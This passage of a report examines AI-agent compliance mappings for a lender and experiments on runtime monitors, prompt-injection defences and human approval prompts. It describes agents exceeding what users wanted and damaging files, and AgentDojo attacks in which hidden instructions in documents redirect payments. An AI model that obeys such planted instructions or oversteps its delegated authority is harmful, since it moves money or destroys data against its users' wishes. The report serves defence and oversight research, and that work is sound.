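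| 3. DORA's detailed rules: protect logs from tampering | The store rejects changes and early deletions | Equal | Attempts to edit and delete entries fail | Decide who administers the store |
| 4. GDPR Article 22(3): human intervention on request | A form puts the request in the officers' queue | Subset | Test requests arrive; a log shows completed reviews | Review the case, with authority to change the decision |
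| 5. GDPR Article 22(4): no solely automated decision based on health or similar data, unless an exception applies | A filter removes payments to known clinics, churches and unions | Intersects | Results on a labelled sample of payments | Look for payments the filter misses |
| 6. SOC 2 CC8.1: authorise, test and approve changes | Release software rejects a new prompt, tool or model without a passed test and an approval | Subset | Records of approved and rejected releases | Judge whether the change is acceptable |
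| 7. AI Act Article 27, deployer: assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | None | Not related | None from the software | Carry out the assessment |
| 8. DORA: have an exit plan for a model supplier that supports a critical function | None | Not related | None from the software | Choose a replacement and test it |

The filter in row 5 intersects with the requirement, meaning that the two only partly overlap. The filter misses some data that the requirement covers, such as a clinic that trades under a doctor's name, and removes some that it doesn't cover, such as payment for a concert ticket bought from a church.

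The software fully meets three of the eight requirements, partly meets three and does nothing for two. Its supplier could truthfully report that 75% are "mapped", because six have a control, and an auditor that 37.5% are fully met. If the supplier left out rows 7 and 8 as organisational matters, the figures would rise to 100% mapped and 50% fully met without any change to the software.

These percentages don't measure the lender's legal position. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a lender that starts using the agent without the impact assessment breaks the Act, even if everything else in the table is in order.

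A superset isn't always better than an exact match. Keeping logs for three years goes well beyond the AI Act's six months, but the GDPR limits how long the lender can store personal data. A control that fully meets row 2 could therefore violate a requirement that isn't in the table.

### What suppliers claim

Sometimes a law itself specifies the match. According to Nannini and colleagues, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. A supplier's mapping has no such legal effect, so its value depends on how carefully the supplier made it.

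In April, Microsoft (2026) launched the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of controls for agents. Microsoft advertises automated compliance grading and mappings to the AI Act, HIPAA and SOC 2. *Compliance*, the index to the mappings, describes them as "internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications", and Microsoft asks users to report claims that the software doesn't meet.

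Three Microsoft assessments show how much a headline claim depends on what the supplier counts. *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) uses the Agentic Trust Framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* uses the CIS Controls, a common list of security measures, and *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) uses the NIST framework. KYE Protocol's *SOC 2* makes a similar claim for a different tool.

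| Mapping | Headline | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Agentic Trust Framework | 25 of 25 requirements "addressed" | 18 fully met and 7 partly met |
| Microsoft, CIS Controls | 67% fully covered | 28 of the 42 measures Microsoft considers relevant; the standard has 153 |
| Microsoft, NIST AI RMF | 12 of 19 "subcategories" fully addressed | The 19 are broad categories, which NIST divides into 72 subcategories |
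| KYE Protocol, SOC 2 | 92% covered | 54 of 61 requirements enforced (89%), plus 2 only designed |

Microsoft's breakdown of the 25 requirements doesn't match its assessment's row-by-row ratings, which list 19 as fully met and six as partly met. The assessment's list of gaps has a seventh entry, about a weakness in one version of the software, which may explain the discrepancy.

Microsoft also grades the same weakness in two different ways. The toolkit learns an agent's normal behaviour to detect departures from it, but loses what it has learned when the session ends. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, Microsoft rates the behavioural baseline requirement as partly met. In the NIST mapping, Microsoft mentions the same limitation but rates risk tracking as fully addressed.

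The NIST category on accountability is a more serious case. Microsoft rates it fully addressed because the toolkit has tamper-evident logs, access roles and a formula for dividing blame among agents. But NIST's text is mostly about people. It calls for clear responsibilities, staff training, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The lender could install all of Microsoft's features without training anyone. Microsoft also gives some categories different titles from NIST's. For example, it assesses supply-chain security under Govern 4, which in NIST's framework concerns an organisation's culture.

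Microsoft does acknowledge important gaps elsewhere in the assessment, and lists the lack of any test for bias as a high priority. A lender would need to know this before relying on the toolkit. Attestix claims less for its own tool in its mapping, *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. It calls the product "evidence plumbing" for an auditor and marks criteria that depend on the organisation as out of scope. A lender using Attestix would have to add those criteria to its own table.

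### Two claims against the AI Act's text

A cross-reference table in Microsoft's NIST mapping links third-party risk management to "Art. 28 (Deployer obligations)" of the AI Act. But Article 28 is about the national authorities that oversee assessment bodies, and the main duties of deployers are in Article 26.

The match would still be poor with the correct number. The toolkit's features for third-party risk include signed plugins, a scanner for malicious tools and limits on where an agent can send data. Blocking unapproved plugins could help the lender follow the provider's instructions, but it does little for the other duties in Article 26, such as assigning competent people to oversight. The relation is "intersects" at best. Microsoft made the match through NIST's framework, so this is also an example of a partial match that doesn't carry over.

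In *EU AI Act Article 12 Compliance for Agentic AI Systems*, AgentLair claims that its product "already does what Article 12 requires", and describes the requirement as automatic, tamper-evident logs. The sentence it quotes from the Act requires only that systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, and doesn't mention tamper evidence. Tamper evidence is still a good idea, and DORA requires banks to protect their logs.

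The claim also omits the purposes that logs must serve. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists three from Article 12(2): identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after launch, and letting deployers monitor the system. The relevant events depend on the system. For the loan agent, they include an unreadable payslip, which a general logging product can't identify as relevant unless the provider configures it to. AgentLair's product can satisfy the duty to allow automatic recording, but it can't meet all of Article 12 by itself.

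*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the article requires much more than the usual logs when people and AI share high-risk work. On this reading, the logs must also record each transfer of authority, points of human oversight, attempts to fix problems and who owned the final decision. The paper presents this as an interpretation and illustrates it with an invented hiring case and the Air Canada dispute. If a regulator adopted this view, the lender could keep row 1 of its table because that row covers only the ability to record events, but it would need new rows for what the records contain.

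### Matching by keyword

Two texts can use the same word but require different things. CC4.1 in SOC 2 is about monitoring controls, and Speakeasy's *SOC 2 for agentic AI* matches it to a product that captures more than 170 types of audit event. But the criterion requires a firm to evaluate whether its controls exist and work. A log of tool calls might supply data for that evaluation, but collecting events is not the same as evaluating controls. Speakeasy says it reuses these product descriptions in its mapping to ISO 27001, another security standard, so they are unlikely to follow either text closely.

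The term "risk management" causes a similar problem. Nannini and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the European standard on quality management for the AI Act deals with risks to people outside it. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses a little interest, so the refusal could rank low among business risks but high among risks to people. NIST's format for set relations helps because it has a field for recording whether a match is based on similar wording, meaning or effect.

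### Counting a feature as a working control

Microsoft calls a category fully addressed if production-ready code, with tests and documentation, meets the category's requirements. This rating applies to the toolkit, not to how the lender has installed it. If the lender installs the kill switch but doesn't connect it to the payment queue, the agent will stop and the queued payments will still go out.

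An automated check can miss this kind of fault. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* gives the example of a tool that confirms encryption is on for the databases it monitors, but somebody still has to find out whether it monitors all the relevant databases. The lender's dashboard could show a payment limit for every agent on its list but leave out a second copy of the loan agent that has no limit. Testing the control itself is safer, for example by having every copy that can reach the payment system propose a payment of €5,001 to a test account.

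Controls that depend on people need a different test. *Article 14 at runtime*, by a contributor to the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, argues that a log nobody reads, or a queue that flags every event, is not effective oversight under the AI Act. This is one person's reading and not the Commission's, but it fits the Act's requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Planting errors in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch them would therefore be a better test than counting completed reviews.

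### Confusing providers with deployers

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that a supplier's documents don't cover the duties of a lender that buys its agent, because Article 26 gives deployers separate obligations and the supplier can't show what happens inside the lender. It adds that many firms couldn't produce within a week an internal record of how they use each high-risk system. It lists the lack of an inventory as the first gap, although the Act doesn't explicitly require deployers to keep one.

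A checklist for deployers from the security company Cequence mixes the duties of providers and deployers. Under "What You Own", it lists both Article 14 and Article 26, including the duty to assign human oversight, and then states that "Cequence covers this". Article 14 is mainly a design requirement for providers. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversight. A log of tool calls can help those people, but the deployer still has to appoint them.

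The lender can avoid this mistake by naming the role in each row, as the table of eight requirements does. If the lender had bought the agent from a software company, that company would be responsible for row 1, and the lender would ask it for proof. The lender would still be responsible for rows 2 and 7.

### Leaving old dates in place

Microsoft's launch post for its toolkit gave August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties and June 2026 as the start of Colorado's AI Act. Both dates were correct in April. On 23 May, a guide by Digital Applied (2026) counted 71 days to the EU deadline, although negotiators had agreed on 7 May to postpone it. The postponement became law in July. A lender that relied on either page today would be working to an EU deadline 16 months too early.

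Careful legal work can contain similar errors. The table of triggers in Nannini and colleagues' paper gives October 2027 as the date for full conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the text gives 11 December 2027. Each row of a mapping should therefore record when someone last checked it against the official version of the law.

When a law is replaced, its duties can change along with its start date, so updating only the date in a mapping may not be enough. A firm that did this for Colorado's AI Act would still be preparing impact assessments that the replacement law does not require.

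## How well do these controls work?

Even an up-to-date mapping shows only which control serves which duty. Measuring how often a control fails and how much legitimate work it blocks requires an experiment. Researchers have run such experiments on policy checks and human reviewers, though mostly with simulated tasks or with programmers rather than loan officers.

### Checking GDPR rules while an agent runs

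Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built C-Trace, a monitor that turns four parts of the GDPR into rules over an agent's trace:

- *Consent*: if a purpose depends on consent, the consent must be on record before the agent uses data for it.
- *Purpose limitation*: every purpose must be one the firm has declared.
- *Data minimisation*: a tool call may carry only the types of data its purpose needs.
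- *Erasure*: after a person has asked for deletion, the agent may not disclose that person's data.

For a call *e* with a single purpose *p*, the minimisation rule is C(e) ⊆ N(p), where C(e) is the set of data types in the call and N(p) is the set the firm has declared necessary for that purpose. One of the test agents does identity checks for a bank, and its N(p) contains address, date of birth, email and government ID. A call that also carried health data would break the rule.

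C-Trace labels the data types and purposes in each message and proposed call, applies the rules, and then allows the step, blocks it or removes the excess data. It recognises consent only from the application's own opt-in mechanism, so typing "I already consented yesterday" has no effect.

The other three test agents worked for a shop, an airline and a clinic. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, and Kahani and colleagues set them up to obey every request, so that the model's own refusals would not be counted as successes for the monitor. They tested each agent on 400 dialogues designed to cause a violation and 100 legitimate ones.

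Without a monitor, all 100 attempts to bypass consent on the bank agent succeeded. With the C-Trace monitor and correct labels, no attack succeeded on any of the four agents, and the monitor stopped no legitimate dialogues. A simple keyword filter stopped at least 98% of the bank agent's legitimate dialogues because identity checks need the data it blocks. C-Trace's rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

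The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because they assume that the software labels every piece of data correctly, and because the program that scored the attacks used the same trace and policy as the monitor. When Kahani and colleagues deleted 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of violations got through. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, C-Trace stopped up to 16% of legitimate dialogues. For a lender with 400 applications a day, 16% would be 64 people whose loans are needlessly delayed. Labelling errors, such as failing to recognise a payment to a clinic, should therefore worry the lender more than the rules.

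C-Trace also leaves out much of the GDPR. Kahani and colleagues exclude impact assessments, breach notification and records of processing, which a monitor inside a single session can't handle. None of the four rules covers automated decisions either. If the loan agent used only permitted data but wrongly refused someone, C-Trace would let the refusal through.

### Security against finished work

Most evaluations of permission systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and sorting email. Some documents in these tasks contain hidden instructions. Researchers count how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

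*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task from the user's request, and ordinary software to enforce them. The model can narrow the rules as the task proceeds, but widening them requires approval. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead derives one fixed set of rules from a firm's written policy. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026), tracks which earlier inputs could have influenced an action. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps sensitive data away from the model and uses a separate program to carry out approved actions.

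| System and tester | Attacks that succeed, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, Yu and colleagues, banking tasks only | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, Yu and colleagues, banking tasks only | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | 25.2% → 1.7% | 79.0% → 57.3% |
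| SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |

The rows cover different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In every row, though, checks outside the model stop most of these attacks and reduce the useful work completed by 3 to 22 percentage points. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, fits the same pattern. According to Yu and colleagues, completion in its main test fell from 84% to 77%, and the drop ranged from 3 to 32 points across models.

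Progent did much better in its developers' tests than in a rival team's. Yu and colleagues used a smaller model, which may explain part of the difference, and the estimate is rough because there were only 16 banking tasks. But they also found that 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent exploited two requests to pay a bill, neither of which named the account. A rule written from such a request can't specify who should receive the money.

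NOMOS stopped those attacks with a rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or dealt with before. The same rule blocked one of the legitimate bills, because its account number appeared only in the bill. Kodathala found a similar problem in a test with two 2026 models, where a strict list of approved payees cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% by blocking a payment to someone new. Most of the lender's borrowers are new payees, so the lender would do better to check whether an account is verified than whether it is familiar.

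A simpler measure, removing unneeded tools before the agent starts, provides much of the benefit. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, it cut successful attacks to 4.2% and left task completion at 72.4%, well above FORGE's 57.3%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) used published test logs to calculate a similar attack success rate of 6.5% for the same measure, with no loss of completed tasks. The loan agent already has this protection because it has only five tools, but one of them pays out money, and removing the others wouldn't stop a bad payment.

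### When checks help the agent finish

Policy checks can also improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on simulated airline and retail customer service, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, though Gemini alone did slightly worse on airline tasks. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned the reason, so the agent could correct itself. The median check took under a millisecond, and the average task took at most 7% longer for the airline and slightly less time for the retailer.

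NOMOS had a larger effect on rule-breaking in the same kind of test. The share of bookings, refunds and other changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

Getting the rules right was harder than enforcing them. Yu and colleagues had a model draft rules from the written policies, and 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts had structural faults. One draft of the policy "authenticate the user before any action" blocked the tools for authenticating users. Software caught these faults before the test began. A lender that installed model-written payment rules without checking them could lock out every applicant.

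A check also needs the right facts. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents on a bank's identity and money-laundering checks, and counted how often a relevant fact disappeared when one part of the system summarised its work for another. A single agent lost none. When a coordinating agent delegated work to others, a 32-billion-parameter model lost 22 of 26 such facts and a stronger model lost one of 18. Some lost facts were warning signs, while others would have cleared an innocent customer. The agents completed the whole job correctly in only 8 of 596 runs, so these figures are weak evidence of how a system good enough to use would perform. They are still another reason for the lender to pass facts such as an unreadable payslip through its own software rather than through a model's summary.

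Results from simulated offices may not carry over to other work. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested three common kinds of policy check on 190 records of coding agents at work. Each led to the right outcome in only 45% to 49% of cases.

Newer models also resist many of these attacks on their own. In Kodathala's test, no attack succeeded against either model, even without an outside check. The models proposed some of the calls the attacker wanted, and the gateway blocked seven of them. But the attack success rate was already zero without the gateway, so the strict payee list reduced the number of completed tasks without lowering that rate. The checks remain useful because criminals adapt their attacks, and 20 trials per model could easily miss a rare failure. Still, Kodathala's result means that the large reductions in the table, several of them measured on models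 from 2024, overstate what a lender would gain with a current model.

### Do people catch bad actions?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

These acceptance rates alone can't show whether reviewers are paying attention, and neither can the rate at which loan officers overturn decisions. Suppose an agent asks for permission 10,000 times, and 20 of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 20 and has an acceptance rate of 99.8%. A careless reviewer who accepts all the dangerous requests and rejects 300 harmless ones has an acceptance rate of 97%. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

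Anthropic arranged an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

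The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify making the automated check the default in its product. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

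Whether reviews save the lender money depends heavily on the catch rate. With a 2% chance of error and an €8 review, a review pays for itself on loans above €400 if officers catch every mistake. If they caught 13.6%, the cut-off would be about €2,900. At 5% it would be €8,000, which is more than the agent can lend, so the lender would lose money on every review. Loan officers may do far better than coding testers, but the lender won't know until it plants errors and counts how many the officers catch.

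Three other studies point the same way, each with a weakness:

- Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while written comments became fewer. The agents' code may simply have improved.
- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. These are people's own accounts, from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.
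- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. Usually the user had switched on automatic approval. In other cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect. The reports can't show how often review prevented damage.

Asking people for approval less often seems to help. Progent's software sent only 6% of rule changes for approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each of those changes. But a reviewer in a security experiment has good reason to be alert. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual commands, so people do object when they see a whole decision. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but they support showing a loan officer the loan and its payment together.

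### What developers disclose and what firms do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four agents.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and a developer may run evaluations it never publishes. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded in some form. The index leaves out specialised products, so a bought-in loan agent wouldn't appear. A lender choosing a supplier would need to ask for test results, since they probably aren't on the website.

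Most figures on firms that use agents come from vendor-funded surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity, which sells identity software. The alliance found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, 32% had records that weren't updated in real time, and 8% had no register. Only 31% could trace an action back to an agent, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*.

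The group also surveyed organisations for the security vendor Aembit. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% ran agents on shared accounts, 31% let them use an employee's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identities (respondents could choose several answers). More than two-thirds couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

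Both sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey found, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion, but the general picture is still believable. Surapani and colleagues, who excluded vendors' marketing from their review, concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let someone contest it later.

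In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, while 13% reported fully autonomous agents. The first approach is roughly what the frameworks for agents recommend. But the answers describe policy, so the reviews may not always happen, and the experiment with the dangerous commands shows that a review can achieve little even when it does.

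### Is compliance work only paperwork?

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues from the 93% acceptance rate that approval prompts aren't a meaningful safety control. The acceptance rate alone can't support this conclusion, but the later experiment largely does, at least for routine coding prompts.

The same experiment shows how compliance evidence can mislead. Suppose the lender's officers approve every payment over €4,000, and its approval log is complete, accurate and tamper-evident. An auditor who checks whether someone approved each payment will find no exceptions, even if the officers are missing 86% of the bad payments.

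Defenders of audits reply that audits give a firm things it would otherwise lack, such as a named owner for each agent, regular tests, and records for investigators. They are partly right. If the surveys are even roughly right, many firms can't list their agents, and a firm can't restrict or switch off an agent it doesn't know about. An auditor who demands an inventory forces the firm to make one. Testing also finds faults, as it did with NOMOS's draft rules.

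How much safety the lender gets therefore depends on what its auditor accepts as evidence. In a compliance mapping, a screenshot of the approval queue fills one row, and so does a monthly count of the planted errors that officers caught. The screenshot takes much less work to produce, so a firm that only wants to pass the audit will choose it unless someone objects.

None of these experiments or surveys compares incidents at firms that hold a certificate, or follow a framework, with incidents at firms that don't. They therefore can't show whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification or a clean SOC 2 report makes an agent safer. A simple comparison could overstate the benefit of certificates, because careful firms may be more likely to seek them. It could also understate the benefit if certified firms keep better records. A certified lender that had 10 incidents and detected eight would look worse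 than an uncertified one that had 20 and detected five. A fair study would look for incidents in the same way at both, for example by sending each lender the same set of doctored payslips.
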